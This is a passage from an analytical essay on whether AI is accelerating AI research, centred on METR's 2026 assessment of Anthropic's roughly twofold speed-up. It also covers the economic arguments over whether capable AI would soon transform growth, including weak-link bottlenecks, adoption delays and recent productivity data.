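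However, some of the best ideas have helped mainly in large models, so small tests might miss them. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint on a speed-up was how long experiments take to run. One said their field already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so abundant labour would not help enormously.

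Researchers at Epoch AI have also suggested that compute could be a bottleneck. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, a 2025 essay by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, discusses the subject. A company could run such an experiment by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive, and suggest varying AI labour instead, or asking managers how much they would gain from doubling each input.

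METR's finding is some evidence against the strictest bottleneck, because AI labour alone could not have made software progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast if labour and compute had equal weights and σ were 0.5. According to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also saw no bottleneck to further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. One could still appear at a fivefold speed-up even if none has appeared at twofold.

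### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the whole loop without first determining how easily its inputs can replace one another. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and in Epoch's data a 1% improvement in software adds about 0.065 points. If the return to research is 1, the loop sustains itself when those 0.065 points raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

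The actual figure comes from comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that scores 16 points lower. When the older model came out, nobody had clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, which was too little for the loop to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely too high, and the uplift applies to labour rather than to all research effort. If labour and the other research inputs have equal weight, four times the labour gives twice the effort. Effort then rises by 4.4% per point, and the loop would have to be about three and a half times as strong as it is. If the real labour uplift was only twofold, the loop would have to be about seven times as strong. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence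 explosion”?*, similarly estimates that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak.

These averages may hide a recent change. If all of the uplift from AI came over the last eight of those points, the recent rate would be 19% per point before adjusting for the weight on labour, and 9% after. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had risen 100-fold in six months.

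In a note about the paper, co-authors Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026). They finished this work before METR's November estimate, so it does not include the latest evidence from Anthropic.

#### When the easy gains run out

Even a loop that passes the threshold might later fall below it. Suppose that training a model needs two processes, each of which uses half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Cutting that process's compute by a factor of 100 reduces the total by just under half, and improving it further saves almost nothing more. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's potential can at most double its efficiency.

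Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where checking the work takes few resources, such as making models run faster, and less where it takes many, such as designing a new kind of network. AI might also become extremely good at improving its own software while improving little at other work. A later discovery, such as a method that lets models learn from a few examples, could spread those gains to other work.

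#### When the money grows too

Assuming fixed compute is less realistic over several years, because useful AI brings in money for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback loop together with the one in which AI speeds up research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research tasks in other sectors led to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as automation spread fast enough. But this route is slower than improving software, and it depends on AI being useful outside AI companies.

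### Faster progress without an explosion

A one-off speed-up raises progress to a faster, constant pace. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the pace keeps rising even without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for the more extreme case in which capability would reach infinity within a finite time.

The accelerating case in the first table is an explosion in this mathematical sense. Each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many would fit into less than four years. No real process could do this, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a reason why the formula would fail well before then. Each trip around the loop takes time because someone must design, train and test the next system. Changing the software around a model may take seconds, but a better method for the main stage of training takes months, and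 a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. If the time per trip can't fall below some minimum, growth can still be extremely fast, but it can't reach infinity by a fixed date.

On this account, progress will more likely speed up as machines replace people in developing AI, continue at a faster but steady rate, and eventually level off. The training data, the type of network or the chips could limit progress at a point far below any limit on intelligence itself.

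We could not tell from early measurements which course AI is on. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% looks like the start of an explosion, but a curve that follows this pattern forever never reaches infinity. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point using a number like the reproduction number in epidemiology. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be fast while it is below 1. A doubling of Anthropic's pace is therefore compatible with either course.

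Forecasts of transformative AI within five years don't depend on an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating. If AI made progress ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

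## Evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research

Almost everything the public knows about how much AI speeds up AI research comes from the companies that do the research. The main exception is METR's investigation at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. This is the most direct evidence for premise 5, but outsiders can check only part of it.

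### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and headcount, and records of how efficiently its methods had used compute and data over the years, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It also shared how much code it wrote, how much it spent on running AI agents, and what employees said about AI's help in internal surveys. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. The work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

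METR did not have full access to information when it assessed Anthropic. The interviews excluded some especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive to share. METR also relied on two Anthropic employees to collect data and do some of the analysis. It worked most closely with these two, and believes they know more than anyone else about measuring acceleration at the company.

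The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence that Anthropic redacted from the public version. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval, presumably because the interval doesn't account for uncertainty about whether the index measures the right thing. METR's staff also disagreed about the speedup, and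 the estimate of a doubling reflects the view of most of those on the project.

### A steeper line or a single jump

The recent part of the trend depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic has used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4 and which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times the old rate. METR says its figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

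TheZvi acknowledges that, based on the public models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise rose at the old rate. If scores had kept rising by 15 points a year and Mythos had added another 14 at once, Anthropic would have gained the same 29 points in the year. But it would gain only 15 the next year, unless it found another improvement of the same size.

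The unreleased models help separate the two explanations, because Anthropic trained them after the jump and their scores rose faster than the old slope predicts. dprkay, who replotted METR's chart in several ways, accepts that a jump alone doesn't fit, but finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. dprkay also notes that two of the unreleased models share dates with public models and score within 1.6 to 1.7 points of them, a gap of about three weeks' progress at the new rate. They are probably versions of the same models, in which case they add little independent evidence. If dprkay's fit is right, progress has sped up by about 60% instead of 90%, which is still within the range that wouldn't surprise METR.

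### How the estimate changes with other data

METR repeated its calculation under other assumptions about the benchmarks and got results between 1.1 and 2.9. For instance, if the newest tests are easier than assumed in the index, the index overstates the newest models' abilities. A result of 1.1 would mean there was hardly any acceleration to explain.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic may simply have been catching up. For example, if the best models from other companies improved by 15 points in a year while Anthropic went from 7 points behind them to 7 points ahead, Anthropic's scores would rise by 29 points, nearly twice as fast as the others'. But the best score from any company would rise by only 22 points, about 1.5 times the usual rate. One reason METR gives for why it may have overestimated the acceleration is that Anthropic's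 early growth, from 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow.

Catching up can't explain continued fast progress once a company is in the lead, and Models 2 to 4 scored higher than any public model. The comparison with other companies may also be uneven, because METR had access to Anthropic's unreleased models but presumably not its competitors'. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered another explanation, that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If so, the other companies' scores are a poor guide to how fast real ability was growing before.

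Epoch's own index, which covers public models from many companies, has shown no similar acceleration since September 2024. This could be because Anthropic's newest models are not public, or because AECI has a different mix of tasks. Either way, the evidence for faster progress is much stronger for Anthropic than for the whole industry.

#### Tasks that are easy to check

AECI consists mainly of tasks with clear answers, so METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Naam's objection to other benchmarks also applies to AECI, which could rise twice as fast while the models' judgment improved no faster than before.

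METR accepts that this may have led it to overestimate the acceleration, but it also saw evidence that real-world effects had sometimes grown faster than AECI. Much of AI research is easy to check. For example, researchers can time a faster piece of training code, or see whether a new method reaches the same score with less compute. The bias matters less for these tasks than for choosing which method to try, where METR's other tests found models weak.

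### How METR inferred the cause

Faster progress at a company that uses a lot of AI doesn't show that AI is the cause. METR first considered training compute, and is confident that faster growth in it doesn't explain the speedup. As a rough calculation, if effective compute used to grow fifteenfold a year, with training compute contributing a factor of five and algorithms a factor of three, doubling the pace would mean 225-fold growth in a year (15 × 15). If algorithms still contributed a factor of three, training compute would have to grow 75-fold. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and would hardly have missed growth that large.

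Hiring, new data and research breakthroughs are harder to rule out. Rodriguez, in the 80,000 Hours script on METR's findings, argues that any of these might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. A breakthrough normally raises scores once. For scores to keep rising twice as fast for a year, Anthropic would need to keep finding improvements at twice the rate, and something must be helping it find them. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since then.

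METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. That is 80% of the increase in pace, not of the research itself. If the pace is now twice what it was, then without AI it would be 1.2 times the old pace, so AI multiplies the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. That factor is about 1.2 if the overall acceleration is only 1.3, and about 2.1 if it is 3.

#### Spending and other inputs

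The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano stress that more spending and other inputs could instead explain the rapid progress. This is a stronger objection than a single breakthrough would be, because spending that grows faster every year can keep progress fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in one quarter of 2026. The company can spend that revenue on staff, data and experiments, none of which counts as compute for training its main models.

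METR had figures for headcount and for how efficiently Anthropic used its data, so it presumably took some of this into account. It guessed that causes other than AI account for about a fifth of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted METR's main reasons for the guess, so outsiders can't see how METR separated AI's contribution from the rest. Separating them completely may not be possible, because some of the extra money pays to run AI agents. If a company gets twice as much research from agents because it spends ten times as much on them, both the agents and the money are responsible.

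In the interviews, employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and much less through work it does entirely by itself. METR saw signs that this autonomous work will soon matter more. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions. He says AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it's hard to say exactly how much. He also relays METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

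METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. Some of Anthropic's growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months, and an average over the whole year would partly hide this. If AI takes over more research tasks, the pace could rise again. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this because its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information.

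### Evidence that outsiders can't check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

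Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other companies speed up, which is plausible. McCandlish adds that the details were commercially sensitive, and accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment much more than METR thinks ideal. Even full access might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

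Anthropic's financial interests don't clearly favour one answer. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment appeared, and investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast. But the same finding suggests that Anthropic has reached a threshold at which its own rules require stricter safety measures, and it came out weeks after the company's chief executive had called on the industry to slow down. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

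METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to TheZvi, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who changed their minds after seeing the data are somewhat more convincing than people who found what they expected. TheZvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report. A subpoena would at least let someone outside METR and Anthropic examine the argument about causes.

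### What employees say about their own speed

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is twice what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because a large productivity gain for individual researchers doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

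The table shows how different the two can be. It assumes, as before, that compute grows fivefold a year, that algorithms previously improved threefold a year, and that labour and compute matter equally for finding better algorithms. It doesn't account for new ideas getting harder to find.

| Uplift for each researcher | Overall pace compared with no AI help |
|---|---|
| 2× | 1.2× |
| 4× | 1.4× |
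| 6× | 1.6× |
| 12× | 2.0× |

A 12-fold uplift therefore fits METR's estimate surprisingly well. But if employees overestimate their uplift by a factor of three, as they easily could in a quick poll, the overall pace would be only 1.4 times as fast.

People also tend to think of speed when they should be thinking of value. An engineer might use AI to make a chart in ten minutes that would otherwise have taken two hours, a 12-fold gain in speed. But if she would never have bothered to make the chart by hand, it was probably not worth two hours of her time. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, participants reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. If Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed and the same ratio held for them, their 12-fold uplift would be about a 6- to 8-fold gain in value.

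Looking back, the survey's participants estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Their estimate for March 2026 was 2 times, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The March 2025 estimate may be too high, since the developers in METR's early-2025 trial were just as sure that AI had helped them when it had slowed them down.

Anthropic has relied on such reports before. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence, because few people took part, the answer options were too coarse and the wording may have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence. It also criticised the company for overlooking that AI might greatly speed up research long before it could automate all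 of it.

In the spring, Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research examined what the claim would mean in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. One straightforward reading is that AI helps the technical staff as much as doing everything four times as fast would. Redwood thought a gain that large was very unlikely. METR's later findings make a large productivity gain more believable, but they concern newer models and don't show that the claim was right in the spring.

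### Anthropic's threshold and its own figures

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of safety rules, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, who cites the July 2026 version, the threshold has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to its research.
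2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

By the time Anthropic meets both, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development.

METR's doubling doesn't necessarily satisfy the first condition. METR compared recent progress with the trend from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's rule refers to the fastest sustained rate of the earlier period. If Anthropic had once sustained 20 points a year instead of 15, the present 29 would be only 1.45 times as fast. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also includes values both below and above a doubling. But the rule also applies if Anthropic merely expects a doubling, which makes the condition easier to meet.

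Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's risk report for February to July still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, partly because Anthropic's models had saturated its best task-based tests.

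In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". A company can therefore reach such a threshold some time before it recognises that it has, because it needs several months of scores to tell a faster trend from one unusually good release.

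In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and raised this to 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment the same week, and Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stands relative to its policy.

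The sequence from "not yet twice" to 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 doesn't show that progress sped up that much between August and November, because at least part of the last increase came from adding unreleased models to the same calculation.

#### Code and the R&D Automation Index

Anthropic said in its August risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its main software, and it had earlier put the share for May above 80%. The share is a weak measure of acceleration, because coding is only part of research and some of the code adds little to research.

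Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September, comes closer to measuring research. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimated share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. According to TheZvi, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027.

An increase from 1% to 26% in six months is remarkable, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is an obvious weakness. The share of work that Claude leads is also a poor measure of how much that work matters. If Claude leads a quarter of the projects but people lead all of those that produce large improvements, automating that quarter will speed up progress less than one would expect from the 26% figure. The few tasks left to people could also limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law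 describes.

### OpenAI and Google

METR's investigation covered only Anthropic, so the evidence about its competitors comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement in the model's system card. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined this level as an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. OpenAI therefore polled its researchers on whether they would prefer such an engineer to its latest model.

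The rating measures uplift for each researcher, not how much faster OpenAI's models improve. The next level in the 2025 framework, "Critical", included a measure of pace that is much stricter than Anthropic's threshold. To meet it, AI had to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

The success rates OpenAI reports for its agents on tasks from its own research are more informative about what agents do, because they show which kinds of work the agents fail at. Naam complains that Anthropic has published nothing as detailed. Anthropic has the better measurement of overall pace, however, so the two companies' evidence is hard to combine. Neither company's evidence shows how much a given rise in agents' success speeds up development of the next model.

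Google has said less about pace. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported in 2026 that AI generates half of Google's new code. That is well below Anthropic's share, but companies may count AI-written code differently, and Google's figure covers a much larger business in which most programmers do no AI research.

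## From capable systems to a transformed economy

Even if AI systems come to do most research and office work, they will count as transformative only once they have changed the world. Premise 6 is that this change would follow soon. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) contrasts AI researchers and company heads, who expect a large effect on growth within decades or even years, with economists, who write papers in which AI raises output by 4% by 2040.

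Most people who put a number on "transformed" use the growth rate. Cotra's threshold was growth ten times faster, or about 30% a year, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use roughly the same one. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts at least 30% by 2040 and criticises the economist Charles Jones, whose fastest scenario reaches 13%. Though well short of Cotra's threshold, Jones's fastest scenario would still feel like a transformation to people living through it, because an economy that grows 13% a year doubles in less than six years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

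Economic growth could also be an incomplete measure of what matters. If AI-assisted research gave people decades of extra healthy life, output figures would include only a small part of the gain.

In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander measures premise 6 more directly with the "diffusion gap", the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI actually doing half of them. If AI gained that ability in 2029, a one-year gap would mean it was doing half of those jobs within the five-year window, while a fifteen-year gap would delay that until 2044.

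### The argument for explosive growth

Economists usually treat labour as an input that nobody can manufacture. Suppose capital has a weight of 40% in production and labour 60%. Doubling the number of machines while the number of workers stays the same then multiplies output by 2^0.4, an increase of about 32%. Doubling them again adds another 32% but takes twice as many new machines. Each new machine therefore contributes less than the last, and investment alone can't sustain fast growth.

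AI that could do any job would remove this limit, because a company could add workers by buying chips and copying software onto them. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output. Better methods raise output further, since every worker can use a method once someone has found it, and a larger AI workforce finds more of them. The extra output can be used to buy more chips, so growth speeds up. Erdil and Besiroglu also expect a temporary boost if machines take over a large number of tasks from people within a few years.

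All of this assumes that AI can replace human labour broadly, including physical labour. If people remain essential for even a modest share of the work, the number of workers will again limit growth.

In spring 2026, Todd estimated that the world's computing power could run the equivalent of about 100 million workers with GPT-5's abilities, about 3% of the number of human workers. If the stock of chips kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025, the AI workforce would match the human one in size in a little over three years. GPT-5 can't do most jobs, though, and a system that could might need more chips per worker.

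Investors would have a strong reason to build those chips. Todd puts the rent for an H100, a common AI chip, at about $2 an hour and typical American white-collar pay at about $50 an hour. If one chip could do one such worker's job, it could earn up to 25 times its present rent. Competition would eventually shrink that margin, but until then companies would want as many chips as factories could make.

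Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections and judged most of them unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They took the objection that automation will be slow more seriously than most of the others. It holds only if AI that can do everything needs far more compute and data than AI that first speeds up the economy. The gains would then arrive over a long period, and growth might never become explosive.

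### Tasks that stay slow

A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that productivity has not grown in proportion. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. American income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that the economy may have needed all of those inventions just to keep growing at that rate.

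Jones calls the slow tasks weak links. Suppose a firm has 100 equally paid employees, and AI takes over the work of 90 at no cost. The other ten do things AI can't, such as visiting customers and inspecting sites. If every sale needs a fixed amount of their time, output doesn't rise until the firm assigns more people to their work. If all 90 displaced employees can retrain for it, output can rise tenfold. It can't rise further however good the AI becomes at the other tasks, which is Amdahl's law applied to a firm.

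Most firms have some room to substitute. Better manuals, for instance, might save some of the customer visits. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the size of the gain depends on σ, the same measure of substitution that economists use for labour and compute in AI research. If tasks that make up a share s of costs become free and nothing else changes,

output multiplies by (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

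The middle column below shows the result of this formula with s = 0.9. The last column shows the result if the 90 freed workers also move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well.

| How easily tasks replace one another | Freed workers stay idle | Freed workers take up the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1× | 10× |
| With difficulty (σ = 0.3) | 2.7× | 27× |
| Somewhat more easily (σ = 0.5) | 10× | 100× |

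Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main estimate. A 2.7-fold increase averages 3.4% growth a year over thirty years, or 22% a year over five. The weak links limit the total gain, but the growth rate also depends on how quickly the 90% becomes free.

The same formula gives surprisingly small gains for the American economy. Software is about 2% of output, so making it free would raise output by less than 1%. Office and other cognitive work accounts for about a third of output, and making all of it free would raise output by about 19%.

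The 19% estimate is probably too low because it is based on the same people and equipment doing the remaining tasks as before. If everyone who used to do cognitive work moved to those tasks, the gain could be as much as 78%. But not every accountant would become an electrician, and those who did would need tools and training, so the true gain would be somewhere in between. That would be a large one-time gain, but far from sustained growth of 30% a year.

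Jones and Tonetti also simulated how automation might spread when it speeds up research as well. If the pattern of American business since 1950 continues, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor gives 13% for 2040, perhaps because the paper is a draft. So Jones takes explosive growth seriously, but expects it only once machines can do nearly everything.

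#### Replies to the weak-link argument

Coey mainly objects that the model improves all tasks through one general stock of ideas, whereas companies choose what to work on. If a shortage of electricians held up a trillion dollars of construction, many engineers, human or artificial, would start working on machines that can wire a building. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI could make people better at the slow tasks without replacing them. It also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that first improves itself and then works on everything else.

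Bottlenecks also did not rule out explosive growth in the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. These replies give good reason to doubt that growth must stay near 2% for decades, but only if AI can eventually do or speed up the slow tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such tasks include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Current robots are far from being able to do any of these.

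Jones adds that weak links could make the harm come sooner than the benefits, because a hospital, for example, needs all its essential systems to work and an attacker needs to break only one. An AI that is superhuman at software could do enormous damage through the financial system while most firms were still deciding how to use it. Such damage would be a kind of transformation that didn't depend on ordinary adoption.

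### How long adoption takes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the speed of economic change will depend on people outside the AI laboratories. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but to take decades to have that effect. *AI as Normal Technology* divides the process into four stages: someone invents a method, someone turns it into a product, individuals start to use it, and organisations and laws adapt. Its historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came from rebuilding the factory around many small motors, which took decades.

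Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion in a guide to their argument, published on the website AI as Normal Technology. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, but most of them may not use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI first offered reasoning models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

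The ChatGPT example also counts against them. Use of reasoning models rose sharply when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, because ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically. Users didn't have to learn anything, so the barrier was in the product and OpenAI could remove it.

Other barriers have little to do with technology. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century systems, although their drawbacks are well known. If lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to produce more documents, each side has more to read and neither is better off.

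Physical tests also add delays. If a medicine takes two years to design and eight to test, instant design shortens the wait only from ten years to eight. But AI could also supply ten times as many good candidates, and with enough clinics and volunteers, ten times as many medicines would arrive after those eight years. Trials and construction therefore delay the first benefits more than they reduce the rate at which benefits eventually arrive. For a forecast limited to five years, the delay matters more than the eventual rate.

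#### Whether very capable AI would remove the barriers

AI that could do everything a skilled employee does might be much easier to adopt than earlier technologies. Companies wouldn't have to redesign their work around it, because it could read the manuals, ask colleagues questions and learn the job as a new employee would. New firms could also start without human office staff and take customers from established firms.

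Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this. They agree in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement in Asterisk with three authors of *AI 2027*, that "strong AGI" developed and deployed within the next decade would not be a normal technology. The statement defines strong AGI as AI that learns, adapts and works alone at least as well as top human workers, but faster and more cheaply. Their co-authors agree that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrives.

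They disagree about whether a company can build such a system in its own laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think the system would have to learn from long use in the real world, at the pace such use allows. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* treats this as one of the main assumptions behind the slow view. If this assumption is right, premises 5 and 6 can't be separated, because slow adoption would also slow the technology's development.

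Narayanan and Kapoor also say their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's findings at Anthropic are some evidence in that direction. But a doubling of pace with people still in charge also fits the joint statement's account of a normal technology, which predicts that automating part of AI research will speed up progress without a dramatic change.

### What the economic data show

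#### Revenue and adoption

Todd's favourite measure of AI's usefulness is revenue, because customers are unlikely to keep paying for something that doesn't help them. AI industry revenue of $100 billion a year would equal about 0.1% of world output.

That is tiny, but the growth rate matters more than the level. If revenue quadrupled each year, roughly the pace of the leading AI companies in 2024 and 2025, it would reach 10% of world output in a little over three years. If it only doubled each year, reaching 10% would take more than six years.

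Counting the firms that use AI can give a very different impression. If a fifth of firms used it and the share rose by half a percentage point a month, it would take five years to reach half of all firms. But a firm that uses a chatbot to write advertising copy counts the same as one that has automated its accounts.

Surveys of workers have the same weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor mention one in which a majority of American doctors used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. Profits can instead understate the gain from AI, because competition may force companies to pass much of it on to customers as lower prices.

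#### Growth and productivity

*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest in a year. Investment in computers and related equipment rose at a rate of 37.4%. But most of AI's contribution came from building data centres, which raises output even if they are never used productively. Consumer spending also grew strongly, and imported chips reduced the total.

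Output per hour is a better guide to what AI does for its users. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the same quarter, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), though quarterly figures are volatile. Over the whole year it rose 2.1%, a figure that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* also gives. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. Productivity is therefore growing faster than before the pandemic, but its growth hasn't sped up as AI has spread.

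If economists' estimates are right, AI's effect on productivity growth should not be clear in the data yet either. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and a reply by Aghion and Bunel that estimates 0.7 points. An increase of less than 0.1 points would be undetectable in a year's data, and one of 0.7 points would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

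Labour's share of American business output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947. This is weak evidence about AI. The share would probably fall if machines were taking over work, but it had already been falling for years before chatbots existed.

#### Young workers

The clearest sign that AI is affecting jobs is among people at the start of their careers. In a 2025 Stanford study of the United States, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen, relative to other workers, in the jobs most exposed to AI. Employment of more experienced people in the same jobs held up. Firms may be using AI for the simple tasks they used to give beginners, but some exposed industries, such as software, had also hired too many people during the pandemic and later cut back. Even if AI caused all of it, the decline would affect a small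 part of the workforce.

#### More code, fewer extra releases

AI is most capable in software, so the gap between capability and output should be clearest there. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

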